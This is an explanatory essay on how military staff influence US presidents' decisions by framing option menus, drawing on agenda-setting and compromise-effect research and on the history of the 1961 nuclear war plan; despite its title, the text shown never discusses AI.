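# How military staff shape a president's choices by framing the options, and what this means for decisions to release AI models

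## How military options reach a president

As commander in chief, the president of the United States has the legal power to decide on the use of force. Military officers usually write the options the president chooses from, and they estimate the troops needed, the financial cost, the possible deaths and the chance of success for each one. Working out who really made a decision therefore requires looking at which options the officers offered as well as which one the president chose.

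In the White House Situation Room on November 11, 2009, Barack Obama told his military leaders, "You have given me one option." He had spent two months asking for a range of options for the war in Afghanistan. Admiral Mike Mullen, the country's most senior officer, replied that they had tried to present a range. Bob Woodward of the Washington Post reported the exchange, and Outside the Beltway's *Woodward* quotes the passage. According to a review of his book *Obama's Wars*, Woodward worked from documents and interviews with senior officials, so the quotes come through people with a stake in the story.

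Both statements can be true, because a list may have several entries but only one realistic choice. The term "option menu" means everything a decision-maker receives: the courses of action, their descriptions, and the accompanying figures and judgments about troops, casualties or chances of success, which are called estimates.

Economists who study organizations distinguish formal authority, the official right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over a decision, which can lie with whoever holds the information. Obama had full formal authority in that room, but his real authority depended on whether he could check the estimates or get an option that his commanders had not written. Economists also call the person who delegates a task the principal, and the person who carries it out, and usually knows more about it, the agent. *Mending the Broken Dialogue* (Davidson, Brooking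 and Fernandes 2016), a Council on Foreign Relations paper that draws heavily on interviews with former officials, applies these terms to the presidency. The president is the ultimate principal and depends on agents who have the expertise but also have their own interests.

### The offices between the president and the planners

The National Security Council (NSC) is the president's forum for security decisions. Its members include the vice president and the secretaries of state, defense and the treasury. Most questions reach it through a series of committees, first of assistant secretaries, then of deputies, and finally of the principals, who are the council without the president. A White House staff of nearly four hundred ran this process in 2016. Only the president or a department's own head can give that department an order, so the committees work mostly by consensus.

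The secretary of defense, a civilian, heads the Pentagon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the military's most senior officers, are a chairman, a vice chairman, and the heads of the services and the National Guard. A 1986 law, the Goldwater-Nichols Act, made the chairman the president's principal military adviser but barred the chairman from commanding forces. Orders run from the president through the secretary to the combatant commands, headquarters that mostly cover one region each. Central Command, for instance, is responsible for the Middle East.

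The combatant commands do most of the detailed planning and hold much of the regional knowledge. In 2013, Central Command employed over a hundred planners, more than some civilian departments had in their central planning offices. But combatant commanders have no seat on the deputies committee, where officials weigh military action against diplomacy and money.

### One request, down and back

Suppose the president's advisers want options for a country that is sliding into civil war. The request goes to the secretary of defense, who sends a directive to the Joint Staff, the officers who work for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Joint Staff refines the directive and passes it to the regional command, where the plans directorate does most of the analysis. In an emergency, the planners start from an existing contingency plan if they have one.

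The regional commander sends back a recommended course of action and possible alternatives. The Joint Staff compares the forces the plan requires with those available worldwide, the secretary's civilian office reviews the plan, and the secretary approves it. The chairman can therefore influence both the request to the commander and the commander's response, despite having no command authority.

A former Pentagon official told Davidson and colleagues that the secretary's office and the Joint Staff try to agree before they go to the White House, because their two votes cancel out if they disagree. This is a sensible tactic, but it probably also means that some disagreements end inside the Pentagon when they might have reached the president as separate options.

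NSC staff sometimes ask the regional command for options directly, and the Joint Staff often leaves the whole job of developing them to that command. The president may then see one commander's view of one region, without learning which forces are available or what moving them would put at risk elsewhere. Commanders without this information may ask for more troops than the country can spare because they sincerely believe the goal requires them.

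Formally, the regional command offers several courses of action. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, a digest of the joint planning manual, describes a seven-step process. Planners open the process, analyze the mission, develop alternative courses, wargame them, compare them and obtain approval for one. They write the full plan only in the last step, so they drop the other courses before working them out in the same detail.

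Detailed military plans take a long time to prepare. The least detailed product is a commander's estimate, a broad look at what might be possible. A base plan adds the concept and the forces involved. Concept plans and operation plans come last, and typically include a schedule of which units move when, with their transport and supplies. Davidson and colleagues report that planners who are short of time do this work for the course they prefer, then add a "high" and a "low" variant in less detail. They give little thought to different end states. The White House then receives three versions of a plan for the same goal, and only the middle one has been thoroughly checked.

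### Goals first or options first

The thin variants result from a circular problem. Officers want a stated goal before they plan, because they can't judge how many troops are enough without knowing what the troops are meant to achieve. In the Joint Chiefs' digest, the objective is the most important element of design and "should be determined first." But presidents want to know the costs and risks before they commit to a goal, because they need them to judge whether it is worth pursuing. General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs from 2011 to 2015, said that politicians are wired to ask for options and work back to objectives, while the military is wired to start with objectives and then develop options.

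Davidson (2013), in *Civil-Military Friction and Presidential Decision Making*, had already traced much of the frustration on both sides to these routines. In Davidson's account, quarrels that look like clashes of personality or politics come largely from a planning process whose designers expected a kind of guidance presidents seldom give.

Timing adds to the friction between civilians and officers. Peter Feaver and Richard Kohn, in a 2021 article that the National Defense University reprints for senior officers, write that civilians put off decisions to keep the president's choices open, while officers press for an early decision so they have time to prepare. Each side's good practice looks like obstruction to the other. A White House that fears leaks may not ask for plans until it expects to use them, and then it wants them immediately.

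During the Syrian civil war, US military planners produced options for more than two years without a settled goal, because the NSC never formally stated an intention to intervene. Crisis planning began in March 2011, and the country changed faster than planners could write. In 2013, senators Carl Levin and John McCain demanded an account of the choices, and McCain said he would hold up General Martin Dempsey's second term as chairman of the Joint Chiefs until he got one. Dempsey answered in a public letter of July 19, 2013. ABC News' *Gen. Martin Dempsey Lays Out US Military Options for Syria* (2013) lists his five options: train and advise the opposition, strike from a distance, impose a no-fly zone, set up buffer zones, or secure the chemical weapons.

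The letter set out options for five different goals, with rough costs and risks for each. Training might require several hundred to several thousand troops and cost $500 million a year at first. The strikes would need hundreds of aircraft, ships and submarines and cost billions. A no-fly zone would cost $500 million at first and could average as much as a billion dollars a month. Davidson and colleagues consider the letter a model because it gave civilians a rough idea of what was possible without a finished war plan for every option.

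A longer list of options can also steer a reader. *US Options in Syria*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, faults Dempsey for giving the drawbacks of every form of action but not those of doing nothing. Inaction was the fallback, meaning what happens if the decision-maker accepts none of the options, and a fallback looks better when its drawbacks are left out. The analysis also calls the strike option a straw man, so large that it invited rejection. In other words, it was a throwaway option, one that staff list expecting a refusal. The analysis favors intervention, and Dempsey had written that whether to use force was for civilians to decide. The criticism that he left out the drawbacks of inaction holds regardless of which side was right about Syria.

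To remedy this, Davidson and colleagues proposed a round of rough options with distinct outcomes before detailed planning starts. Doctrine has moved part of the way toward this. The edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning* that replaced the 2011 manual added a requirement for multiple feasible options at the combatant command level. But the options don't have to differ in purpose, and the later digest still puts the objective first.

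### How closely civilians should question officers

Whether recommending a single plan is a fault depends on one's view of the officer's job. The classic view comes from Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957), which military schools still teach. It describes officers as professionals in the management of violence. Civilians set policy and leave the conduct of campaigns to officers, who in return obey them and stay politically neutral. On this view, a commander who brings the president one well-made plan has done what a professional should.

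Admirers of this division of labor cite the 1991 Gulf War, when Washington left General Norman Schwarzkopf largely alone and the ground fighting ended in a hundred hours. Davidson and colleagues note that Schwarzkopf then negotiated the cease-fire without clear instructions from the White House or the State Department. He allowed the Iraqi army to keep flying helicopters, a military detail that turned out to be a political decision when the army used them in killing thousands of Shia and Kurdish rebels.

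Eliot Cohen argues in *Supreme Command* that civilian leaders should probe, and at times overrule, their generals on such details. He argues that leaders such as Lincoln, Clemenceau and Churchill succeeded in war because they did this. He calls the proper relationship an "unequal dialogue", in which officers speak frankly and the civilian has the last word.

However, the dialogue between civilians and officers has to be real. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld bargained the long-standing war plan down from 385,000 troops to 145,000, with 130,000 in reserve, and told planners to do without the usual deployment schedule because he disliked the numbers it produced. General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, said publicly that stabilizing the country would take between 350,000 and 500,000 troops, and he ended up isolated. In this case a civilian shaped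 the estimates, and few officers objected.

Feaver's agency theory focuses more on how a principal controls agents who know more than it does than on who ought to decide. Civilians choose how closely to monitor officers, which takes time and uses up goodwill. Officers decide how faithfully to follow civilian wishes, partly based on how likely they are to be punished for not doing so. The Strategy Bridge's *Improving Advice and Earning Autonomy* treats this work as an empirical challenge to Huntington, because his neat separation of civilian and military roles may have matched reality in only a few American cases. Feaver insists as firmly as Cohen that civilians have the final say, and he and Kohn write that elected civilians have "a right to be wrong."

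### Where a staff can shape the choice

A staff can influence a decision through which options it presents, how fully it develops each one, which estimates it attaches, when it delivers the options, and what becomes public.

The simplest way for military staff to shape a president's choice is to leave an option out. James Steinberg, Bill Clinton's deputy national security adviser, recalled that in the late 1990s the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff "simply did not want to provide options" against terrorist groups such as al-Qaeda. The administration gave most of the work to the CIA, so the military's reluctance did not end the effort, but it changed which agency acted and under what legal limits. A former State Department planner similarly complained that the Pentagon's two choices were nonintervention and World War III.

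Staff can also shape the choice less visibly, by working out their preferred plan in more detail than the others. If the president asks whether the low-end option can succeed, nobody will have done the analysis needed to answer, though staff will have prepared for the same question about the plan they prefer.

Military estimates tend to be high. Huntington wrote that officers' sense of duty inclines them to overstate the threat rather than understate it. Officers also reason that a larger force wins faster and exposes each soldier to less danger, while civilians may assume that fewer troops means fewer casualties. A high estimate can rule out an option that no one has argued against, and few people in the White House can recalculate the figure.

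The Strategy Bridge article, written by someone who had sat in the lower-level committees, recounts that military representatives often said a paper was on its way but they could not comment until the secretary or the chairman had seen it. In many cases the paper surfaced only at the deputies' or principals' meeting, which left diplomats little chance to fit their own tools to it.

Publicity makes it harder for a president to reject military advice. Officers often call their recommendation their "best military advice," and Feaver and Kohn explain why civilians can hear a threat in the phrase: if the president rejects the advice and it leaks, critics can use it against the president. The fear of a leak can also keep civilians from asking for options. When George W. Bush was considering an intervention to stop the killing in Darfur, military advisers would not discuss options without a formal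 request. Civilian officials assumed that such a request would leak at once, so they never made it. Officers also fear leaks, because a hypothetical option mentioned in a meeting can be reported in the press as something the military supports.

Military staff can do all of this without meaning to steer the president. Under doctrine, planners choose a course and then develop it. Cautious planners give higher estimates. There are too few planners for the work, and those who write options for a new crisis also run current operations and keep the contingency plan for Korea up to date. Davidson and colleagues say that detailed planning takes weeks, though NSC staff who wait that long for an answer often suspect that the Pentagon is stalling. But the Strategy Bridge article describes a tendency among some officers to limit options or withhold information to shape the outcome.

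Either cause would produce a set of options with one finished plan between two rough outlines, so the options alone are not enough to tell which was at work. Better evidence includes whether officers refused to write up an option the president had requested, what they told one another at the time, and whether the estimates changed when the preferred answer did.

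## Why the author of a list of options can steer the choice

A staff that writes the options can influence the result without deceiving anyone. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, showed this for local referendums on public spending, where officials propose a budget and voters can only approve or reject it. In their model, the proposer wants as much spending as possible, knows what the voters want, and is the only one who can put a figure on the ballot. If the voters reject it, spending reverts to a level set by law, such as zero or last year's budget. Romer and Rosenthal had in mind officials such as school superintendents, who may sincerely believe their service is worth the money.

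### An offer the leader can only accept or refuse

In an invented example of the model, a leader has to decide how much effort to put into a war, on a scale that starts at 0 for staying out. The leader's ideal is 20 and the staff's is 60. The staff offers a single plan, and if the leader rejects it, the result is 0. The leader prefers outcomes closer to 20 and accepts any plan that is no worse than staying out. Staying out and a plan of 40 are both 20 points from the leader's ideal, so the leader accepts anything up to 40. The staff proposes 40 because it is the acceptable plan closest to 60.

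The leader ends up with twice the effort they wanted and is no better off than with no plan, even though nobody hid anything and the leader was free to refuse.

More generally, if the fallback *r* is below 20, the leader accepts any plan up to 40 − *r*. The staff therefore proposes 40 − *r* or its own ideal of 60, whichever is lower.

| Fallback, as the leader sees it | Largest plan the leader accepts | What the staff proposes |
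|---|---|---|
| −40 | 80 | 60 |
| −20 | 60 | 60 |
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 30 | 30 |
| 20 | 20 | nothing larger can pass |

Effort can't really fall below zero, so the negative figures represent a leader's belief that staying out would be a disaster, as bad as an outcome 40 or 60 points from the ideal. If the staff says doing nothing would be as bad as −20, the leader accepts 60, which is everything the staff wanted. But if doing nothing is really worth 0, the leader ends up 40 points from the ideal, when refusing would have left them only 20 points away. The right to refuse guarantees the leader an outcome no worse than inaction, as long as the staff doesn't exaggerate how bad inaction would be.

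Romer and Rosenthal's proposer can't exaggerate in this way, because the law sets the fallback and the voters know what it is. Military staff have more freedom to exaggerate, since they usually describe the consequences of inaction as well as the plan. Officers who want to stay out of a conflict can instead make inaction look better, which shrinks the range of plans the leader will accept. Dempsey's letter on Syria would tend to have that effect, whatever he intended.

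In one of Romer and Rosenthal's examples, a highway department wants to replace a bridge and must demolish the old one to do it. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the condition of the old one. But the worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve. Similarly, a leader in a bad enough crisis may accept a very large plan even if a small one would serve just as well.

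Romer and Rosenthal concluded that zero-base budgeting, a reform meant to cut waste by making agencies justify their whole budget from nothing, may strengthen the agency that writes the proposal. This is because the fallback is zero, and legislators will not let an important program drop that far. By the same logic, a leader with a tolerable fallback, such as a small mission already under way, is harder to push.

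In the example, the staff lose their power if the leader can add an option of 20 to the list, because the leader will pick it however bad the fallback is. Romer and Rosenthal compare the proposer to a monopolist and suggest that competition over the agenda would weaken the monopoly, but they leave open whether it would remove all of the proposer's power or only some. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), a study from the California Institute of Technology, concluded that control of the agenda alone can be enough to control a group's decision, within limits that its researchers had not yet determined.

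Adding an option is harder for a president than for the leader in the example. An option of 20 needs a plan, a list of forces and an estimate of whether it would work, and the officers who wrote the original list usually supply all three.

### When a superior follows a proposal unchecked

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, worked out when better information gives someone control. In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among several projects that look identical until someone studies them. At least one project is so harmful that picking blindly is worse than doing nothing. Both can put effort into learning which project is which, and the superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*.

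An informed superior picks the project they like best, worth *B*. An uninformed superior accepts whatever an informed subordinate proposes. The proposal suits the subordinate first, but on average it still brings the superior a fraction α of *B*, and that beats doing nothing. The superior's expected result, before subtracting the cost of finding out, is

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α × *B*.

In an invented example, *B* is 100, α is 0.6, and the subordinate learns the facts 90 percent of the time and the superior 20 percent. In 100 such decisions, the superior makes an informed choice 20 times and approves the subordinate's proposal 72 times. Nothing happens in the other 8 because neither side knows enough. The superior has formal authority in all 100 cases but real authority in only 20. Deferring is still sensible because it brings the superior an average of about 63 per decision, compared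 with 20 if they refuse every proposal they can't check.

Aghion and Tirole expect superiors to check more when the stakes are high and when they trust the subordinate less. Superiors check less when they have many matters to supervise, because they have less time for each, and when a decision is due soon. The high stakes of decisions on war should make presidents look closely, but these decisions are often urgent and compete with a president's other work for time.

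A subordinate whose proposal mainly serves their own interests might therefore gain by submitting it late. Aghion and Tirole raise this possibility without modeling it fully, and add that the superior could take the lateness as a reason to examine the proposal more closely. The Pentagon's late papers fit this pattern, although slow clearance would cause the same delay.

Close supervision also has a drawback in this model, because subordinates who expect to be overruled put less effort into finding good projects. If the two sides' interests differ enough, subordinates also withhold information that would help the superior check their work. This complicates Eliot Cohen's case for probing generals on the details, because a president may lose some of the benefit of probing when officers volunteer less information.

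An uninformed superior can still refuse to approve a project until the subordinate proves that it is not harmful. This works only if the superior can verify the evidence. A president can verify how many brigades are available much more easily than how an enemy will respond to them.

### Advice that anticipates the answer

Advice can go wrong even when adviser and leader agree on which plan is best. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an adviser who ranks the plans as the leader does but gains nothing if the leader chooses none of them. The adviser alone knows what each plan is worth but can only make a recommendation.

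In their example, plan one is worth either 1 or 7 and plan two either 4 or 6, with each value equally likely. Plan two is better on average, at 5 against 4. Suppose the adviser always recommends the better plan. Plan one is better only when it is worth 7, so if the adviser recommends it, the leader knows it is worth 7. If the adviser recommends plan two, it could be worth 4 or 6, which averages 5. If doing nothing is worth 5.25 to the leader, the leader will accept a recommendation of plan one but reject a recommendation of plan two.

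The adviser anticipates this and distorts the advice. When plan one is worth 1 and plan two is worth 4, the adviser recommends plan one 40 percent of the time, though both sides would prefer plan two. Because the adviser now recommends plan two in fewer of these weak cases, its average value when recommended rises to exactly 5.25. The leader then accepts every recommendation of plan one and one in four recommendations of plan two. The adviser has no reason to change strategy, because a certain 1 is worth as much as a one-in-four chance of 4.

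Che and colleagues call this pandering, and it makes a good fallback less useful than it was in the referendum model. As the value of doing nothing rises from 5 to 5.5, the adviser panders more, and the leader's expected result falls from 6 to 5.5. Above 5.5, the leader ignores the advice and does nothing. When the adviser panders, the leader would do better to hand over the decision entirely, which would give an expected result of 6.

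Chung and Harbaugh's *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts* tested these ideas in 2011 on 80 students at Indiana University. Half played consultants and half played clients. Only one of two projects, A and B, was good, and only the consultant knew which. The client could instead choose a third project of known value, but then the consultant earned nothing. In one version, a good A paid the client $10 and a good B only $5, so clients leaned toward A from the start. When B was the good project, consultants recommended A anyway 62 percent of the time. When A was the good project, they recommended B 3 percent of the time. When the two projects paid the same, false recommendations for A fell to 11 percent.

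Pandering makes the historical record harder to interpret. If a president approves what the staff proposed, the staff may have steered the president, or it may have proposed only what it expected the president to accept. Either way, the record contains a memo followed by an approval. To tell the two cases apart, a historian needs to know what the staff wanted before it learned what the president would accept.

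### The pull of the middle

All of these models assume a leader who knows what they want. Adding a throwaway option does not change such a leader's choice. If the list in the first example offers 0 and 40, adding a plan of 100 has no effect, because 100 is further from 20 than either of the others.

People who have written lists of options think the throwaway ones influence the choice. In *Military Force and the Fallacy of the Middle Way*, Paul Pillar, a former US intelligence officer, describes a technique that he says veterans of government know well. The staff lines up three options by cost or risk and puts the one it wants in the middle, and the boss often takes it because it looks balanced. Officials arranged their options for Vietnam this way in 1964, and so did the officers who presented three troop levels for Afghanistan in 2009.

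Pillar's main point is that the middle option on a list may not be moderate. One end of the list may be far more extreme than the other, or the options left out may be mostly on one side. He applied this to the 2016 debate over whether the next president should use more force than Barack Obama had but less than George W. Bush. Because he regards Bush's invasion of Iraq as extreme by the standards of earlier American policy, he thinks the midpoint between the two presidents is well toward the forceful end of the full range of options.

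His essay is an insider's account and doesn't measure how often the technique works. Bosses might also choose middle options because those options are often the best, or because the staff prepared them most carefully. Experiments can separate these explanations by keeping an option the same and changing only the options around it.

Marketing researchers have found in many experiments that people choose an option more often when it lies between two others, which they call the compromise effect. Simonson and Tversky (1992), in *Choice in Context*, showed people pictures, descriptions and prices of cameras from a store catalog. When 106 people chose between a $170 model and a $240 model, half took each. Another 115 people could also choose a $470 model, and 22 percent of them took the cheapest camera, 57 percent the middle one and 21 percent the most expensive.

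Adding the $470 camera cut the cheapest camera's share by more than half and slightly raised the share of the $240 one. If people had fixed tastes, the $470 camera should have drawn buyers mostly from the $240 one, the camera nearest to it. To explain the result, Simonson and Tversky suppose that people compare the options with one another and give disadvantages more weight than advantages. This favors the middle option, because its disadvantages are small while each extreme option has a large one. The effect persisted when people looked over five cameras before choosing from the short list, so ignorance of what else was on the market can't explain it.

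An option can have this effect even if nobody can choose it. The same paper reprints an experiment by Simonson in which people chose between a calculator battery that lasted 12 hours, with a small risk of corrosion, and one that lasted 14 hours, with a somewhat higher risk. One group also saw a 10-hour battery with no corrosion risk, marked as unavailable, and 34 percent of that group picked the 14-hour battery. Another group instead saw an unavailable 16-hour battery with a still higher risk, and 60 percent of that group picked the 14-hour one. This suggests that an option everyone knows is impossible could still make the one next to it look reasonable.

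*Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989), the original report of the effect, found it stronger among people who expected to justify their choice to others, as presidents always do. But *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect* points out that explanations based on justification assume a person who is torn between the main alternatives and looks for a reason to pick one. A president who already has a firm view should be harder to sway.

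People's preference for the middle option sometimes hurts one extreme more than the other. Simonson and Tversky found that a $40 cassette player and a $150 one were about equally popular when people saw only those two. When the list also included a $65 player, 9 percent chose the cheapest and 43 percent the most expensive. People avoided the lowest quality much more than the highest price. If leaders treat the chance of success like quality and the number of troops like price, a three-option list would hurt the smallest plan most and leave the largest fairly attractive, though this is a guess based on how people chose cassette players.

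Shifting the whole range of options also shifts the middle one. Sharpe, Staelin and Huber found that people chose larger soft drinks when the experimenters dropped the smallest size or added a bigger one. A staff could use this effect to raise a commitment while still offering a middle option. People also picked objectively more extreme options from larger sets in the nine studies of *Seemingly More Extreme*, which had 9,671 participants. Large sets tend to contain several options near each end, which makes any one of those options look less extreme.

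A related trick adds an obviously worse version of the favored option. When Simonson and Tversky let people trade $6 for an elegant pen, 36 percent did. With an unattractive pen also on offer, 46 percent took the elegant one and only 2 percent the other. The evidence for this "attraction effect" is more mixed. The pen result was only marginally significant, and attempts to reproduce two of the 1992 paper's attraction experiments have failed. *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did find a robust effect, though its strength depended on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or graphics.

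The compromise effect has held up better, but its size is uncertain. *The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect* (Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt, 2011) pooled 83 comparisons from 13 studies. On average, an option's share of choices rose when it became the middle one. Moving the outer options further away did not reliably strengthen the effect, so a staff may gain little by making its throwaway options more extreme.

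*A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (Neumann, Böckenholt and Sinha, 2016), a later paper by the same researchers, pooled 142 observations and confirmed that people choose middle options more often than others. Differences in method changed the strength of the effect by up to three times its average size. The effect was weaker when people traded price against quality. It was stronger when the options had more dimensions to compare and when qualities were described without numbers, both of which are common in war plans.

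*Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, finds that adding an extreme option reliably raises the middle option's share relative to the option at the other end, but raises its share of all choices only weakly, because the new option also draws some people away from the middle one. In the camera study, the middle model's share against the cheapest rose from 50 to 72 percent, while its share of all choices rose only from 50 to 57 percent. The share of all choices is what matters to a staff that wants one particular plan approved.

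None of these experiments tested officials choosing among war plans. The closest evidence comes from Neumann and colleagues, who found no significant difference between undergraduates and other participants, so the effect is probably not limited to students. But unlike people choosing products in an experiment, a president spends weeks in meetings where rival advisers attack each option, at least when the process works, and that ought to weaken the effect.

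### Discounting and inflation

Leaders can learn these tricks too. A president who suspects the staff has padded its request can approve less, and a staff that expects a cut can ask for more.

Suppose officers believe a mission needs 30,000 troops, and the president usually approves two-thirds of what they request. They ask for 45,000. If the president starts approving only half, they ask for 60,000. The mission still gets 30,000, and the padding does little harm as long as both sides understand the rule. But problems arise when only one side follows it. If a commander honestly asks for 30,000 and the president halves the request, the mission gets 15,000. If a new president takes a request for 60,000 literally, he or she either sends twice the force the mission needs or drops the plan as too expensive.

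Staff can inflate their descriptions of the fallback in the same way. In the worked example, a leader who assumes the staff always exaggerates by 20 points will take −20 to mean 0. The staff can respond by describing inaction as −40. If exaggerating carries no penalty and nobody can check, nothing stops the exaggeration from growing, and the leader eventually learns nothing from the description and has to rely on their own judgment.

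Real advisers seem to stop short of that, partly because many people dislike lying. Chung and Harbaugh counted how often each of their 40 consultants lied when lying paid. Seven lied at least 80 percent of the time, and eight lied less than 20 percent of the time. A leader who discounts every adviser's advice by the same amount will trust some advisers too little and others too much.

The clients in that experiment had difficulty discounting biased advice correctly. When they knew that consultants earned $10 for selling A and $5 for selling B, they accepted 45 percent of recommendations for A and 77 percent of those for B. Given how often the consultants lied, accepting A about 68 percent of the time would have paid best. Chung and Harbaugh note that people in an earlier experiment, by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore in 2005, made the opposite error and trusted openly biased advisers too much.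 It is therefore unclear whether a leader who knows about an adviser's bias is likely to trust the advice too much or too little.

In another version, half the consultants earned more for selling A, and the clients couldn't tell which half. The other consultants knew that recommending A would look self-interested, and when A was the better project, they recommended B 51 percent of the time. Clients accepted recommendations for B slightly more often than they should have, although with only four sessions this could be chance. An officer whom civilians suspect of always wanting more troops has a similar reason to ask for fewer than the job needs.

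Even so, biased advice was better than none. Clients earned about $27 on average, and they would have earned $20 by ignoring the consultants. If the consultants had never lied and the clients had trusted them, they would have earned $37.50.

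## The US nuclear war plan, 1961 to 1974: one plan and the attempt to add others

The first comprehensive US plan for nuclear war, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962 (SIOP-62), took effect in April 1961. It had 14 numbered options, but all of them drew on the same list of targets for the same purpose. They differed mainly in how many bombers and missiles would be ready to launch. John F. Kennedy's aides asked for a smaller attack option that same year, and Richard Nixon ordered plans for a range of limited attacks in 1974, but presidents did not have such options until the late 1970s or early 1980s.

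### One list of targets

Before SIOP-62, several commanders planned their own nuclear strikes, often against the same targets. In August 1960, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered a single plan and gave the job to General Thomas Power, head of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the air force's long-range bombers and missiles. Burr (2007) finds from SAC's declassified histories, in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, that most of Power's planning staff came from SAC and used its familiar methods.

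*The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1961), the text of Kennedy's briefing on the plan, describes how the planners cut a list of more than 80,000 potential targets to 3,729 installations they considered essential. One weapon could destroy several neighboring installations, so 1,060 aim points covered them all. Under Option 1, the forces always on alert would launch 1,004 aircraft and missiles with 1,685 weapons. Option 14, which needed at least 14 hours of preparation, would involve 2,244 aircraft and missiles with 3,267 weapons. Both options would hit military targets and cities together.

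Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) describes a June 1961 report in which the Joint Chiefs estimated how many people the war plan would kill. The full force would kill 108 million people in the Soviet Union. The report gives this as 54 percent of the population, but 54 percent of its population figure of 217 million is 117 million. About 104 million people would die in China, even if China had stayed out of the war, and 2.6 million in Poland. The alert force alone would kill about 80 million people in the Soviet Union.

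The plan was large partly because it required a high chance of getting a weapon to each aim point. In February 1960, President Dwight Eisenhower approved the mix of military and urban targets and set the minimum chance at 75 percent. The planners reached an average of about 85 percent, and the Joint Chiefs' report gives 95 percent for targets that directly threatened the United States.

Carl Kaysen's *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a memo by a Harvard economist on the White House staff, puts the chance that an average weapon would reach its target at about 57 percent. If weapons fail independently, two give an 81 percent chance that at least one arrives, three give 92 percent and four give 97 percent. Raising the requirement from 75 to 95 percent therefore doubles the number of average weapons needed per aim point, from two to four. Eisenhower had approved only the minimum, so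 the planners had a lot of influence over the scale of the attack.

The army, the navy and the commanders in the Atlantic and Pacific were among the first to object. They thought the plan excessively destructive, as did Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky. Field commanders also worried about fallout on friendly populations. Power kept to the existing guidance. Admiral Roy Johnson, his deputy on the planning staff from 1961 to 1963, later said that SAC people wanted to "kill, overkill, overkill" because it brought them prestige, more forces and a larger budget. Johnson was a navy officer describing a rival service almost twenty years later, so his view of its motives calls for some caution.

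### The case for a single plan

The plan appalled Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense. In May 1961, his deputy pressed the Joint Chiefs for selective options and a reserve force in a memo. Daniel Ellsberg, a Pentagon official, had drafted it. That July, Kennedy heard a briefing on the effects of nuclear war. According to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs*, this may have been when he told his secretary of state, "And we call ourselves the human race."

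On September 13, 1961, briefers told Kennedy that the plan was "designed for execution as a whole." He could withhold strikes on some targets, and could even rule out direct attacks on cities, but they warned that this carried grave risks. The first attackers would clear a way through air defenses for later ones, so leaving out some strikes would endanger others. Nobody could quickly change the plan after the order was given, and the enemy might destroy any weapons held back.

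The briefers also argued that sparing cities would achieve little. About 800 of the roughly 1,000 aim points were military, but many of these were close to cities, and fallout would kill many millions of people anyway. The Soviets might not be able to tell a purely military attack from a total one. If a surprise attack on the United States wrecked communications, a long list of options would cause confusion when commanders most needed simple orders.

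These were serious arguments, and several rested on real limits of 1961 weapons. But the briefing text gives no figure for the loss of effectiveness, so Kennedy could not weigh it against the lives a partial attack might save. General Maxwell Taylor, his military representative, advised him to find out whether the loss was "so serious as practically to eliminate the option." That advice is attached to the *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer, September 19*.

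### A smaller attack for Berlin

The question was urgent because of Berlin. In June 1961, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had given the West until December to accept a German peace treaty that would change the status of West Berlin, and the Berlin Wall went up in August. If Western troops had tried to fight their way to the city and lost, the only nuclear plan available would have been SIOP-62. Kaysen asked whether killing up to 54 percent of the Soviet population was an appropriate next step after the defeat of three divisions.

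Kaysen's memo of September 5 sketched a surprise attack on the Soviet forces that could reach the United States. He counted 88 aim points: 46 for bombers' home bases, 26 for the bases they would stage through, and 16 for missile sites. The staging bases could be hit an hour later, which left 62 points for the first raid. Two-thirds of these were in pairs close enough for one bomber to hit both, so 41 bombers could cover all 62. To allow for losing a quarter of the aircraft on the way, 55 would have to enter Soviet airspace, flying low to avoid detection. Kaysen thought the first raid would probably kill not much more than 500,000 people.

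These estimates were at least as uncertain as the planners'. Kaysen called his figure for losses "quite arbitrary" and admitted that 41 bombers could be too few. Some Soviet weapons might survive, and he calculated that even a few megatons on American cities could kill 5 to 13 million people. But he argued that peace might no longer be possible, leaving the president to choose between the small attack and SIOP-62. Here the proposal came from a civilian, and as in the referendum model, a terrible fallback made a very risky proposal easier to accept.

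Kaysen also drafted an order for alternative plans, with a progress report due on September 25. *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume VIII, National Security Policy*, a collection of documents from the State Department's Office of the Historian, notes that no such report was found. Kennedy sent Power a list of questions. He asked whether he could leave out certain targets or whole areas and, if not, how soon Power could develop a plan that allowed it. He also asked whether he could stop the attack if the enemy surrendered.

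The short record of their meeting on September 20 contains no answers to these questions. Power said that the Soviet Union might have many times more long-range missiles than the 20 launch pads found so far. He also said that if nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should strike first. Taylor and General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, disputed his reasoning about the missiles. A national intelligence estimate issued the next day put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers.

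In his October response to Kaysen's memo, Lemnitzer called SIOP-62 "far better than anything previously in existence," according to Burr's *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (2001). Lemnitzer accepted the need for flexibility but said too few US forces could survive an attack to allow much of it, and he pointed to improvements in the next plan. Burr reads this as a tacit rejection that left Kennedy with no alternative to the massive attack.

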